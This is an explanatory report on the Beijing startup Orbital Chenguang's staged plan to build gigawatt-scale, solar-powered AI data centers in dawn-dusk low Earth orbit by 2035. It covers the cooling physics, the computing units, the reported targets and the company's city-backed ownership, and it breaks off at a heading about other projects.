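# Orbital Chenguang's plan for gigawatt-scale AI computing in orbit by 2035

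## What a data center in orbit is

Orbital Chenguang (轨道辰光), a Beijing startup controlled by a city-backed research institute, plans to run AI computers on solar power in low Earth orbit. The finished system should exceed one gigawatt by 2035, according to the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) report *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*. As of December 2026, one test satellite, Chenguang-1, is in orbit with a maximum power of 6 kilowatts, and its operators have just opened it to space and AI companies across China as a test platform, according to the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) report *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线运行 北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026).

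A gigawatt is roughly 170,000 times 6 kilowatts. What would fill that gap is a space data center: a large group of servers in orbit that takes its power from sunlight and gets rid of its heat by radiating it away. (The company's full name is Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology Co., Ltd., and some English reports call it Orbit Twilight or Orbit Dawn.)

### Cards, power and cooling

On the ground, an AI data center is a set of warehouses full of specialized chips that use as much power as a small city, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and building permits. Chinese sources count the chips in cards (卡). A card is one AI accelerator chip mounted on a board with its memory. A server commonly holds eight cards, and a large data center links thousands of servers so they can work on the same model.

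The cards also account for most of the cost. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study, estimates that the computing hardware for one gigawatt costs $25.6 billion. It assumes the same price on the ground and in orbit, so moving to orbit changes only the cost of what surrounds the cards.

Most of the equipment around the chips supplies power or cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and if that heat isn't removed, the chip slows down and then fails. Operators on the ground blow air or pump liquid past the chips and vent the heat into the atmosphere, often using a lot of water. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta, which are very good at cooling, use 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for it. The industry measures overhead by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a site uses to the part that reaches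 the computers. A site at 1.0 would use no electricity for cooling or lighting. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, uses 1.3 for an ordinary new data center in its cost model.

One gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. Watts measure the rate of energy use, and the industry measures the size of data centers by their power. The largest data center that Epoch AI tracks, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That figure covers only the computers, so the whole site draws more. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

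Orbital Chenguang's goal for 2035 is to match in orbit the gigawatt that the biggest ground site reached in 2026. That would still be a noticeable addition to China's data center capacity. The country's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to a China Academy of Information and Communications Technology figure cited in the People's Daily (人民日报) article *太空算力，将数据中心搬上天* (2026). That works out to an average of about 22 gigawatts. The 上海证券报 report puts each orbital center at about one gigawatt, with servers on the scale of a million cards, which leaves about one kilowatt for each card and its share of everything else on board.

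### An orbit along the edge of night

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Orbital Chenguang's plan calls for an altitude of 700 to 800 kilometers, where a satellite circles the planet in about 100 minutes. In many orbits at that altitude, it spends up to 35 of those minutes in Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A data center in one of these orbits would need very large batteries or have to stop work each time it passed through the shadow.

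Earth-observation satellites have long used an orbit that helps with this, called a sun-synchronous orbit, which keeps a constant angle to the sun all year. Earth bulges a little at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At this height, a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, which takes the satellite close to both poles, makes the plane turn by just under one degree a day, the same rate at which Earth moves around the sun. The orbit suits camera satellites because they cross each place at the same local time of day, with the shadows falling the same way.

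Operators can choose what angle the orbital plane keeps to the sunlight. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the plane is roughly at right angles to the sunlight. The satellite follows the terminator, the line between day and night, and the sun shines on it past the edge of the planet. Orbital Chenguang has chosen this orbit, and a rendering in IBM's *One giant leap for AI* shows a future satellite of the American startup Starcloud in the same type of orbit.

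Sunlight in this orbit is nearly continuous, though not quite the 24 hours a day described in the Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026). Earth's axis is tilted, so the line between day and night shifts with the seasons, and the orbit cannot follow it exactly. For two or three months around one of the solstices, a satellite at this height passes through Earth's shadow for somewhat under 20 minutes of each orbit. It loses only a few percent of its sunlight over a year, but its computers need batteries or must idle during each pass through the shadow.

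There are no clouds or haze above the atmosphere. Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, while NSDPI repeats a figure of eight times. The ratio depends heavily on how sunny the ground site is. The lower range is the fairer comparison, because a company that wanted cheap solar power on Earth would build somewhere sunny.

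### Cold, and a very good insulator

The second attraction the company cites is the cold. When the project became public in November 2025, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Institute to build space data centers*, relayed the promise of a stable environment at minus 270 degrees Celsius and "highly efficient passive radiation cooling". Cheng Bin, an assistant professor of aerospace engineering at Tsinghua University, described space to the *Beijing Daily* as a natural cold store at minus 269 degrees.

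The temperatures are about right, since the faint radiation that fills space is a little under three degrees above absolute zero, but the comparison to a cold store is misleading. Food in a cold store cools because cold air flows past it and carries heat away. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away from a hot chip. It insulates a server in orbit just as the vacuum between the walls of a thermos flask keeps coffee hot.

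One way out remains. Every warm object gives off infrared light, and light crosses a vacuum without trouble. A radiator is a panel that gets rid of heat by this means: a coolant or some other conductor brings the heat from the chips, the panel spreads it over a wide surface, and the surface emits it into space. No other method works continuously. (A spacecraft can also boil off a stock of fluid, until the stock runs out.)

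The heat a radiator sheds depends on its area and, very steeply, on its temperature. The temperature of the sky matters much less than advertising suggests. A cold sky helps only by sending almost no heat back, so a warm panel would work nearly as well facing a sky at minus 150 degrees as one at minus 270. The sun and the Earth do send the panel a lot of heat, so designers try to keep radiators edge-on to the sun. A dawn-dusk orbit makes that easier because the sunlight always arrives from about the same side.

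Zheng Wen, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for microsatellites, describes the cooling problem in 中国之声's *中国科学家为何要把算力“打”上天？* (2026), an explainer from China's national radio. The low temperature on the side facing away from the sun helps somewhat, but Zheng names heat as the first reason nobody has managed large-scale computing in space, because shedding it by radiation alone requires a huge surface. The second reason is particle radiation, in which high-energy particles pass through a chip and turn zeros into ones.

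Chenguang-1 carries early versions of the hardware. Its solar cells concentrate sunlight, and its radiator is a flexible panel that uses graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well.

### POPS and PFLOPS

A data center's power in gigawatts doesn't determine its computing speed, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures speed separately, in units of the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip. The leading sites in mid-2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI projected 1.4 million for the most powerful site of 2026.

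Reports on Orbital Chenguang also use two similar-looking units, PFLOPS and POPS. The P stands for peta, a million billion. One PFLOPS is a million billion floating-point operations per second, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a movable decimal point, allowing the numbers to be very large or very small. One POPS is a million billion operations per second, usually on short whole numbers. A TOPS is a thousandth of a POPS.

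Chenguang-1 is rated at 25,000 TOPS, or 25 POPS, in a format called INT4. An INT4 number takes up four bits, so it can have only 16 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit number. Trained AI models can often work with such coarse numbers, and short numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can process many more of them per second. As a rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles the rating, so a card's INT4 rating could be four times its 16-bit floating-point rating. But the ratio varies between chips, and some chips do not support some formats, so there is no fixed rate for converting POPS to PFLOPS.

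Reports of the company's own targets also differ in their units. The 上海证券报 report gives 1,000 POPS for the first stage of the plan, while *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) gives 1,000 PFLOPS. The first stage is supposed to use 200 kilowatts, which works out to 5 TOPS per watt if the unit is POPS. Chenguang-1, with 25,000 TOPS and 6 kilowatts, comes to a little over 4. These similar ratios suggest that the target counts the same low-precision operations as the satellite's rating and that PFLOPS is a mistake, though this is an inference from two numbers.

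Comparing the computing speeds of different projects means little unless the figures refer to the same number format. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which put its first 12 satellites into orbit in May 2025. Together they have 5 POPS, and the fastest has 744 TOPS, according to 反熵 (2026), in *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空*. On paper, Chenguang-1 alone is five times as fast as all 12, but the two figures may not use the same format. The same caution applies to comparisons with the 82,000 "P" of AI computing that Beijing had on the ground by mid-2026, which the 北京日报 explains in floating-point operations.

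### Space data and ground data

"Computing in space" can mean two businesses with very different prospects, and Orbital Chenguang intends to enter both. The company distinguishes them by where the data come from. In the "space data" business (天数天算, literally "sky data, sky computing"), computers in orbit process what satellites collect. In the "ground data" business (地数天算), users on Earth send work up to computers in orbit, which send back the results. Only the ground-data business would replace data centers on Earth.

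Processing space data in orbit makes sense because the data are already there and sending them to the ground is slow. A single remote-sensing satellite can produce about 0.1 petabyte a day, according to an estimate in EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). One of the fastest links that 反熵 describes, a laser connection from a Chinese Academy of Sciences satellite, carries 120 gigabits per second. At that speed, one day's data would take almost two hours to send, but a satellite in low orbit stays in view of a ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. Liu Guang, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the 北京日报 that much of what satellites record is never sent down and goes to waste.

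Even a modest onboard computer can greatly reduce the data a satellite must send down. On the Three-Body satellites, one model recognizes and classifies gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant explosions. For some tasks, it cuts the data sent down each day from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds. The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications already runs a regular experimental service of this general kind on its 16-satellite Tiansuan constellation, with more than 100 users so far, according to Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026).

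None of this needs a gigawatt. When another Chinese satellite was launched in September 2026 to process its own pictures of the Earth, Uko (2026), in *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*, called it "a far cry from an orbital data center". In the 人民日报 article, Guo Liang, a chief engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, describes a progression from single satellites that filter their own images, to constellations whose satellites share spare capacity, to large dedicated computing nodes that serve users on the ground. Chenguang-1, with one eight-card server, is near the start of that progression. Cheng Bin considers it well ahead of the small processors on earlier satellites and a basic building block of a data center, but far short of the thousands of cards in a ground facility.

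An orbital data center loses this advantage when the data comes from the ground. A chatbot user in Shanghai gains nothing from having the answer computed 750 kilometers overhead, so the orbital center has to beat a ground data center, with its grid connection and repair crew, on price or the availability of power.

Sources also disagree about which computing work from the ground would suit an orbital data center. NSDPI considers training AI models the strongest early use, since training runs in batches and can tolerate delays on the link to Earth. Forethought considers answering users' requests a good fit, because each request is independent, and training a bad one, because thousands of chips must exchange results at every step and today's links between satellites are far too slow for that. Forethought's argument is stronger for a fleet of separate satellites, because the chips exchange much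 more data with each other than with the ground. Orbital Chenguang, however, intends to dock modules together in orbit into large centers. Physical connections between modules would remove the bottleneck but would require construction in space on a scale that nobody has yet tried.

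## What the company plans to build, and in what stages

Zhang Shancong, Orbital Chenguang's chairman and chief scientist, made the plan public on 27 November 2025 at a meeting that Beijing's science and technology commission held with the Astro-future Institute. Zhang also heads the institute, which controls the company. Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025) lists the commission ahead of the research institutes and companies planning the project, so the gigawatt target is as much the city's as the company's. The company's constellation is also called the "926 Project" (926工程), as in Liu Yihe's survey of Chinese orbital computing plans, *太空算力“星”途* (2026).

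The press accounts of the meeting give only an outline of the plan, with an orbit, the main parts of the system, three stages and a few numbers. Some of the numbers conflict, and a few of the ratios between them look odd.

### Modules that dock into large centers

The system has three parts. Spacecraft in a dawn-dusk orbit, 700 to 800 kilometers up, do the computing. A relay system carries data to and from them, and a control system on the ground runs the whole system.

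The relay, though mentioned only briefly, is important because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes over any given city only a few times a day, around dawn and dusk. That is often enough to download a batch of images, but not to answer people using a chatbot. To serve users on the ground around the clock, the operators need either ground stations all over the world or other satellites that pass the data along. A relay would also help Earth-observation satellites, whose operators can typically download less than 10 percent of what the satellites collect, according to Chen in *Beijing's new frontier for AI computing is 800 kilometers above Earth*. Yang and Wang report that the first relay satellites are due by 2027, together with several trial computing satellites. None of the accounts of the meeting gives their number, orbit or capacity.

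The computing part sets the plan apart from most others in China. Zhang wants to build modules on the ground, launch them separately and dock them in orbit until they form a center of about a gigawatt, large enough to train and run very large language models. According to Tang, the test satellite Chenguang-1 is the standard module for this and has roughly the computing capacity of one server on the ground. "Objectively speaking, its computing capacity is not large," Zhang said, "but we need to take this small step first."

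A one-gigawatt center would need about 170,000 modules of roughly 6 kilowatts each, so the production module would have to be larger. The center would need 10,000 modules of 100 kilowatts, or 1,000 modules of one megawatt. The International Space Station, the largest structure ever assembled in orbit, took more than a decade to put together, and its solar arrays supply roughly 200 kilowatts at most. Each one-megawatt module would therefore have to be several times as powerful as the whole station. The published outline doesn't give the size of the production module, which affects the number of launches and dockings more than anything else does.

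Docking would remove the data bottleneck between separate satellites, but docked modules can shade each other's solar panels, and radiators that face each other absorb each other's heat. A large center will therefore probably be flat and spread out, which lengthens the cables between the chips.

Every joint also needs a connector that all the builders agree on, which they don't yet have. Ding Botao, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told Liu that orbital computing urgently needs four sets of standards. The first would cover the mechanical and electrical interfaces of computing hardware, which builders now customize for each project.

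The chips will also differ between modules. If assembly takes five years, the last modules will carry processors several years newer than those in the first. Liu Guang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told the Beijing Daily that getting models to run across different chip designs is a key step in enlarging a space data center, and that the academy is working on this with the satellite's developers. Ground data centers also end up with mixed chips, but their operators can replace old servers.

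The design uses concentrating solar cells for power and flexible radiators for cooling. In a concentrating array, lenses or mirrors collect sunlight from a wide area and focus it on small cells, so the builder needs less of the expensive cell material. But the array must point accurately at the sun, and the concentrated light makes the cells run hot. A flexible radiator folds or rolls up for launch, so a large panel can fit inside a rocket's nose cone, which is only a few meters wide.

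The Beijing Daily says the tests of both on Chenguang-1 are meant to check and settle the technical route, so the institute may still change its late-2025 design.

### One gigawatt or sixteen

Reports differ on the planned size of the finished system. Xinhua reported a single centralized system with a power capacity "exceeding the gigawatt level", divided into sub-centers. Yang and Wang reported 16 centers with an estimated total of 16 gigawatts. The 上海证券报 report, which has the fullest text of the plan, describes a system of more than one gigawatt made up of several data centers of about one gigawatt each. Chen gives the same description in English.

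These accounts can be reconciled. Sixteen centers of about one gigawatt make 16 gigawatts, and any system of several such centers exceeds one gigawatt. The number of centers is still uncertain, and only Yang and Wang give one. Their article quotes Zhang and attributes the 16 centers to the institute, so the figure probably did come from there, but they give no date for it.

The statements that give a date describe a smaller plan. Xinhua's sentence about 2035 refers to "a large-scale space data center", in the singular. Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) also describes the aim as one data center in space by 2035. After the launch of Chenguang-1, Hu Shujuan's *京沪抢抓太空算力未来产业* (2026) again gave the size as more than one gigawatt and did not mention 16.

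The evidence best supports a plan to eventually build several centers, possibly 16, of about one gigawatt each, with total capacity passing one gigawatt by 2035. Little evidence supports a target of 16 gigawatts by 2035, which would equal almost three quarters of the average power that all of China's data centers drew in 2025.

The 上海证券报 report describes the number of cards in each center as 百万卡级别, which means "on the order of a million cards". Xinhua and Chen both overstate this as "millions of cards". Even a million cards would get only one kilowatt each, including supporting equipment. Nvidia's H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, and newer Nvidia chips draw more than a kilowatt. Three million cards would get 333 watts each, less than half of an H100's maximum draw.

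One center could run a million cards if the chips are modest. The plan allows a kilowatt per card, which is in line with Chenguang-1. That satellite has eight cards and a peak power of 6 kilowatts, or 750 watts per card including its other systems. The same center could power only about half a million of today's most powerful chips, though each would do more work.

Orbital Chenguang's finished design calls for a few very large spacecraft, each made by docking many smaller ones together. The trade publication SpaceNews inferred that the project would take thousands of satellites, which fits that design poorly. Thousands is a reasonable estimate for the modules that rockets would have to deliver, since 5,000 modules of 200 kilowatts make one gigawatt. It is also possible for the earlier stages, in which the company plans constellations of separate satellites. Thousands of satellites would be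 a natural guess for most orbital computing projects. The Three-Body constellation should eventually have thousands, according to China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025), and Shanghai's "Xingshu" plan ends with a thousand.

### The three stages

Zhang's timetable covers about ten years. The 上海证券报 report and Chen give the same outline, and Tang adds a computing target for 2030.

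| Years | Technology to develop | What goes into orbit | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Power supply and cooling | Test satellites, then a first constellation for space data | 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS |
| 2028–2030 | Assembly in orbit, at lower cost | A second constellation, for ground data | 400,000 PFLOPS (Tang only) |
| 2031–2035 | Mass production, launch in large numbers, docking | Large centers for "space-based primary computation" | More than one gigawatt |

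The phrase in the last row is Chen's translation of 天基主算, which means that space would become the main place for computing. Yang and Wang write more cautiously that the facilities of the 2030s "could one day support" training and operating advanced AI systems.

The order of the stages makes sense commercially because the company starts with the less demanding space-data business and serves users on Earth only after it has cut its costs. Yang and Wang report that the aim for 2028 to 2030 is a cost comparable to that of a ground data center, a much stronger commitment than the phrase "reduce construction and operating costs" in the Chinese text of the plan. Reaching parity by 2030 could let the large centers of the 2030s pay for themselves, but the company plans to start mass production in 2031 either way, and the outline contains no condition that would stop it.

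### 2025 to 2027: the first 200 kilowatts

The first constellation should deliver 1,000 POPS from 200 kilowatts, or 5 trillion operations per second per watt. Chenguang-1 delivers a little over 4 trillion, so the plan requires only a modest improvement on hardware that has already flown, which a newer chip could provide.

Orbital Chenguang would need 40 copies of Chenguang-1 to reach 1,000 POPS and 33 or 34 to reach 200 kilowatts. A larger second-generation satellite could reduce the number to a few.

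For comparison, the largest computing constellation in orbit in November 2026 had a capacity of almost 50 POPS, according to 东方财富网's *总算力规模达近50POPS！ 全球在轨最大算力星座在中国* (2026). The Chinese company Guoxing Aerospace (国星宇航) owns it and launched its second group of satellites in October. Orbital Chenguang would need 20 times that capacity by the end of 2027, if both figures measure operations in the same number format.

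The Three-Body constellation has the same final target of 1,000 POPS, but its developers plan to spread it over thousands of satellites, with half a POPS or less on each. That is about a fiftieth of Chenguang-1's rating. Both projects need software that makes many satellites work as one computer. Liu Jie, a vice president of the cloud company UCloud, told Liu Yihe that this software has to divide up work as it arrives, move it between satellites and take over when one fails. This is much easier with 40 satellites than with thousands.

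By the standards of ground computing, 1,000 POPS is small. If the figure counts INT4 operations, it equals about 250 PFLOPS at 16 bits by the four-to-one rule of thumb. An H100 delivers about one PFLOPS at that precision, so the whole constellation would match about 250 H100s. That is plenty for sorting satellite images and running a mid-sized language model, which is all the "space data" business needs at this stage.

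The schedule has already slipped by about half a year. In November 2025, the developers had finished Chenguang-1 and expected to launch it by the end of that year or early in 2026. The 上海证券报 report still gave the first half of 2026 as the launch date, and the satellite reached orbit on 24 July. A delay like this is ordinary for a first satellite, but it used up a sixth of a three-year stage and left 17 months for the stage's remaining work.

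### 2028 to 2030: a 400-fold jump

The 2030 target is the most doubtful number in the plan. Tang, citing the Beijing Daily, writes that the constellation's computing power should reach 1,000 PFLOPS within three years and 400,000 PFLOPS by 2030. The 上海证券报 report and Chen both describe the 2030 stage without giving a computing figure.

Taken at face value, this is a 400-fold increase in three years, or more than sevenfold a year. At 5 trillion operations per second per watt, 400,000 POPS would need 80 megawatts, which would take more than 13,000 satellites like Chenguang-1. The planners then allow five years to reach one gigawatt, 12.5 times as much power, which requires growth of about 66 percent a year. The fastest growth is therefore planned for the years when the company is still learning to assemble things in orbit, before it starts mass production.

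If better chips doubled the work done per watt between 2027 and 2030, 40 megawatts would be enough, which is still 200 times the power of the first constellation.

The target is harder to interpret because Tang gives PFLOPS for both years, probably by mistake. The mistake may have come from the way Chinese newspapers often write only "P", as the Beijing Daily does for ground data centers, where the letter refers to floating-point operations. A journalist who saw "P" alone in the plan for orbit could easily have expanded it the same way. English coverage of the plan contains worse errors, such as Chen's article calling the company "Beijing Rail Transit Chengguang Technology", because 轨道 can mean either an orbit or a railway track.

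If the 2030 figure counts INT4 operations, it corresponds to about 100,000 PFLOPS at 16 bits, or 100,000 H100s, as much as the leading ground sites had in mid-2024. If it counts 16-bit floating-point operations, the company would need about four times the power, or 320 megawatts, before it starts building the large centers.

Tang adds that 400,000 PFLOPS equals the present capacity of all the data centers on the ground in China. That is plausible as a floating-point total. Beijing alone had 82,000 PFLOPS in mid-2026, after adding 22,000 in half a year, so it had about 60,000 around the time of the meeting. But the comparison probably overstates the planned constellation's relative capacity. China's data centers draw about 22 gigawatts on average, 275 times the 80 megawatts calculated above. Engineering differences between orbit and ground don't explain such a gap, so much of it must come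 from how capacity is counted. The national total includes many ordinary servers that do little AI arithmetic per watt, and the orbital figure probably counts operations on shorter numbers. Converted to 16 bits, the 2030 constellation would have slightly more computing power than Beijing had in mid-2026.

The 400,000 figure is better treated as an aspiration than a milestone, because only one article gives it and it fits poorly with the rest of the timetable. The technical goals for this stage are firmer. By 2030, the company should have shown that it can join modules in orbit and that users on the ground will pay for the result.

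### 2031 to 2035: mass production

In the last stage, starting in 2031, the developers would build satellites in batches, launch them and dock them together, completing the gigawatt-scale data center by 2035. Beijing's rocket companies should carry out most of the launches, according to Yang and Wang.

If the company reaches 80 megawatts in 2030, it will have five years to add another 920 megawatts, or about half a megawatt every day. That would take about five 100-kilowatt modules a day, or a one-megawatt module every two days, and each module would have to leave the factory, reach the right orbit and dock. If the company misses the 2030 target, the daily rate hardly changes, because 80 megawatts is such a small part of the total, but the company would start this stage with much less practice.

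At 5 trillion operations per second per watt, a one-gigawatt center would have 5 million POPS. By the same conversion as before, that equals about 1.25 million H100s, close to the 1.4 million that Epoch AI projected for the most powerful ground site of 2026. Chips in 2035 will surely do more per watt, so the real center should be faster. But chips on the ground will improve too, so the comparison between a gigawatt in orbit and a gigawatt on Earth will stay about the same.

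How useful the docked design is also depends on the number of operations per watt. If a single module in 2035 can run a large model by itself, the company could answer users' requests from separate satellites and skip most of the assembly. Only training the largest models would still need thousands of chips in one place. The planners have not explained publicly how they would divide a center between training models and answering requests.

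### The targets one year later

On 27 November 2026, exactly a year after the announcement, the project's backers met again in Beijing. Press reports of the conference mention no revision of the targets, but they don't repeat them either. The fullest account, the Beijing News (新京报) report *北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展，稳步推进“算力上天”* (2026), doesn't mention the targets of 200 kilowatts and 1,000 POPS, and gives no new date or size for the gigawatt-scale system. The same is true of the shorter reports in the Beijing Youth Daily, the People's Daily and Yicai.

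For 2027, Zhang announced a second-generation test satellite, more experiments in orbit, and further work on power, cooling and assembly. The aim is to move from testing technology to "small-scale demonstration" (小规模示范应用). Assembly in orbit was originally planned for 2028 to 2030, so research on it is starting early. The first constellation was due by the end of 2027, but it does not appear in Zhang's reported remarks.

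That could mean the company has quietly scaled back its plans, or it could mean very little. Even 200 kilowatts is a small-scale demonstration compared with a gigawatt, and a newspaper report of a conference leaves out a lot. 上海证券报 repeated the full targets as recently as June 2026. But at the end of November 2026, the company had only 6 kilowatts in orbit and 13 months to add the other 194. That would take about 33 more satellites as powerful as Chenguang-1, or four with ten times its power. The conference reports mention only one new design, which is still in development.

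## Who runs the company and who stands behind it

The Astro-future Institute set up Orbital Chenguang in late 2024 as its first spin-off. In June 2026, a month before the test satellite flew, Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) described the company as still in engineering verification (工程验证), meaning it was checking whether its designs worked and had no finished product to sell.

### One company, several names

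The company's various English names come from one Chinese legal name, 北京轨道辰光科技有限公司, which appears in full in China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*. The names vary because 辰光 is hard to translate. 辰 can refer to the stars or to an hour of the morning, and 光 means light. Some translators use "twilight", some use "dawn", and others leave it as Chenguang.

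The institute's full name is 北京星辰未来空间技术研究院. Beijing newspapers shorten it to 星空院, which a translation program may turn into something like "Starry Sky Institute".

### Zhang Shancong

Zhang Shancong heads both the company and the institute and is the project's main public voice. In *Beijing space lab targets orbital data centers for AI era* (Seibo, 2025), Zhang argues that data centers on the ground are reaching their limits because they take up large sites, use more and more electricity, and can remove only so much heat with air.

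Little public information is available about the rest of the management. Zhang is the only manager mentioned in the China in Space article or in the 上海证券报 article, which has the fullest description of the company. The 上海证券报 article doesn't mention a chief executive, finance director or head of engineering, and it doesn't cover Zhang's career before the institute.

That gap makes the plan harder to judge. A company that plans to build thousands of spacecraft needs people who have run factories and large construction projects, and outsiders can't tell whether it has them. Zhang's double role also raises an ordinary governance question. If the institute designs a satellite and the company pays for it, Zhang heads both the seller and the buyer.

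### The chain of control

上海证券报 names the institute as the company's actual controller (实控人). In Chinese company law, the actual controller is whoever can direct a company's conduct through ownership, contracts or other arrangements, so the institute need not hold a majority of the shares. The article also calls the institute the controlling shareholder, which suggests that its control rests at least partly on shares, but the article doesn't give a percentage. The institute was still in control in June 2026, after the company had sold shares in three funding rounds within three months.

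It is less clear who controls the institute. According to China in Space, the computer maker Lenovo and the Beijing city government have together backed it with at least 140 million yuan ($20.5 million), though the article doesn't break down the amount. Companies listed on a Chinese stock exchange must trace control upward to a person or a state body. Orbital Chenguang is unlisted and doesn't have to, so the published chain of control ends at the institute. The evidence therefore supports the description "city-backed" but not "city-owned".

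Two city bodies back the institute. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission funds research and plans the city's technology policy. The Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park manages Beijing's main high-technology zone, which grew around the universities in the northwest of the city. In practice the two commissions work as one organization, and their officials hold joint titles. The Chinese press calls Gong Weimi and Guo Lantao, who have both spoken for the project, deputy directors of both commissions.

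Tang reported in November 2025 that the commissions announced the construction plan themselves. In July 2026, the project gained a laboratory for space-based computing systems with Beijing key laboratory status, which the city gives to research groups in fields it wants to develop. The laboratory announced its first research grants in November, for subjects including power in space and efficient cooling, according to the Beijing News. The grants are for members of the project's consortium.

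### What the institute does and what the company does

Accounts of Chenguang-1 differ on who built it. Shanghai Securities News credits Orbital Chenguang, working with a consortium of 24 companies and research institutes. The Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, credits the institute as the satellite's overall designer and as leader of the research on the key technologies the partners share. The paper's long report on the launch doesn't mention the company, and neither do the Beijing News and Beijing Youth Daily reports on the November 2026 conference, where the institute announced that the satellite was open to outside users. Zhang said there that the institute would develop the second test satellite with the consortium.

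The most likely explanation is that the institute does the research and overall design, while the company raises the money and would own and run the commercial system. This fits 上海证券报's description of the company's core task, which includes selling computing services to users around the world. So far there has been a lot of research and design and very little commercial service, which would explain why the institute gets most of the attention in Beijing.

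The reports don't make clear which of the two owns Chenguang-1, so the satellite may not be one of the company's assets.

### The consortium

The meeting in November 2025 also launched an "innovation consortium" (创新联合体), a common arrangement in Chinese science policy in which a lead organization gathers companies and institutes to work on a shared technical problem. The members remain independent. Xinhua reported that this consortium has 24 members, led by the institute and its affiliated companies. They are supposed to build the data center, combine it with mobile communications, new materials and new energy technology, and find commercial uses for data from space.

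The Beijing Daily names three suppliers for Chenguang-1. Jiguang Xingtong (极光星通) provided the laser terminal, which sends and receives data as pulses of light. Yidong Yuhang (易动宇航) developed the electric thruster, which needs little propellant because it uses electrical power to expel it at high speed. Guoke Huanyu (国科环宇) was responsible for the integrated electronics unit. The newspaper doesn't name the maker of the eight AI cards, which is the most important supplier for the full plan because a million-card center would need a manufacturer that can deliver that many.

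By July 2026, the institute was coordinating nearly 30 commercial space organizations, according to the Beijing Daily. That number probably includes some suppliers that aren't formal members, because both November reports describe the membership growing directly from the first 24 to 54. The 54 members cover satellite manufacturing, launch, tracking and control, and applications. The Beijing Youth Daily reported that some members signed agreements at the conference to move into Beijing's "satellite town" (卫星小镇), a cluster of space companies.

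The growth from 24 to 54 members shows that companies see some advantage in belonging, and the laboratory's grants are an obvious one. It is weaker evidence of progress toward a gigawatt, because the reports don't describe any promise by the new members to invest, supply hardware at a given price or buy computing time.

Orbital Chenguang has also looked for help outside Beijing. In April 2026, China in Space reported that the company had signed an agreement with the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with a long history in aerospace, for joint research on energy management in larger orbital data centers. Energy management means dividing the power from the solar panels between the computers, the batteries and the rest of the spacecraft, and cutting off a faulty part before it damages the others. This is routine on a single satellite, but in a center made of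 many docked modules, power would have to cross the joints between them, and a short circuit in one module could affect its neighbors.

### City policy and national policy

When the plan became public, Gong said that space data centers would become one of the main focuses of Beijing's program to become an international center of science and technology, and that the city would increase its support. A year later, Guo told the November 2026 conference that Beijing had made building space data centers one of the program's priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan period, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The program covers Beijing and the surrounding region, so this is a regional priority, not part of the national plan.

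City officials have repeatedly described what they hope to gain. Guo spoke of a new industrial chain and a "closed commercial loop" made up of reusable rockets, computing constellations and AI applications. Beijing has a particular interest in the rockets. Its new "Rocket Street", in the south of the city, is home to more than 200 commercial rocket companies, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing scales up commercial aerospace industrial layout* (2026). These companies need customers, and a data center assembled from thousands of modules would be an enormous one. The city could therefore gain from the project even if computing in orbit never became cheaper than computing on the ground, as long as someone else paid for the launches.

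Guo, a city official, called the space data center new national infrastructure, but national policy is more reserved. In the spring of 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that it would support "forward-looking research" on computing in space and the industry's orderly development, according to the Global Times article *Beijing launches space computing innovation center, first in nation* (Zhang and Li, 2026). The ministry's statement included no target in gigawatts. In Chinese industrial policy, "orderly" is often a hint that officials don't want every city to build its own version of the same thing.

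The national body with a gigawatt target is the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a company that is the main state contractor for the country's rockets and spacecraft. In January 2026 it proposed to establish a gigawatt of space data centers by 2030, five years earlier than Orbital Chenguang's date. CASC's target is harder to believe, since even the doubtful 2030 figure in Orbital Chenguang's plan works out to only about 80 megawatts.

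According to China in Space, it is unclear what role CASC wants. The corporation could develop the data centers itself, perhaps drawing on its work on solar power stations in space, or it could coordinate commercial companies that build them. Orbital Chenguang's prospects depend a good deal on this choice. CASC would be a competitor with its own rockets and satellite factories if it built the data centers, but it might give the startup a share of a national program if it coordinated the work.

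### Two other projects in the same city

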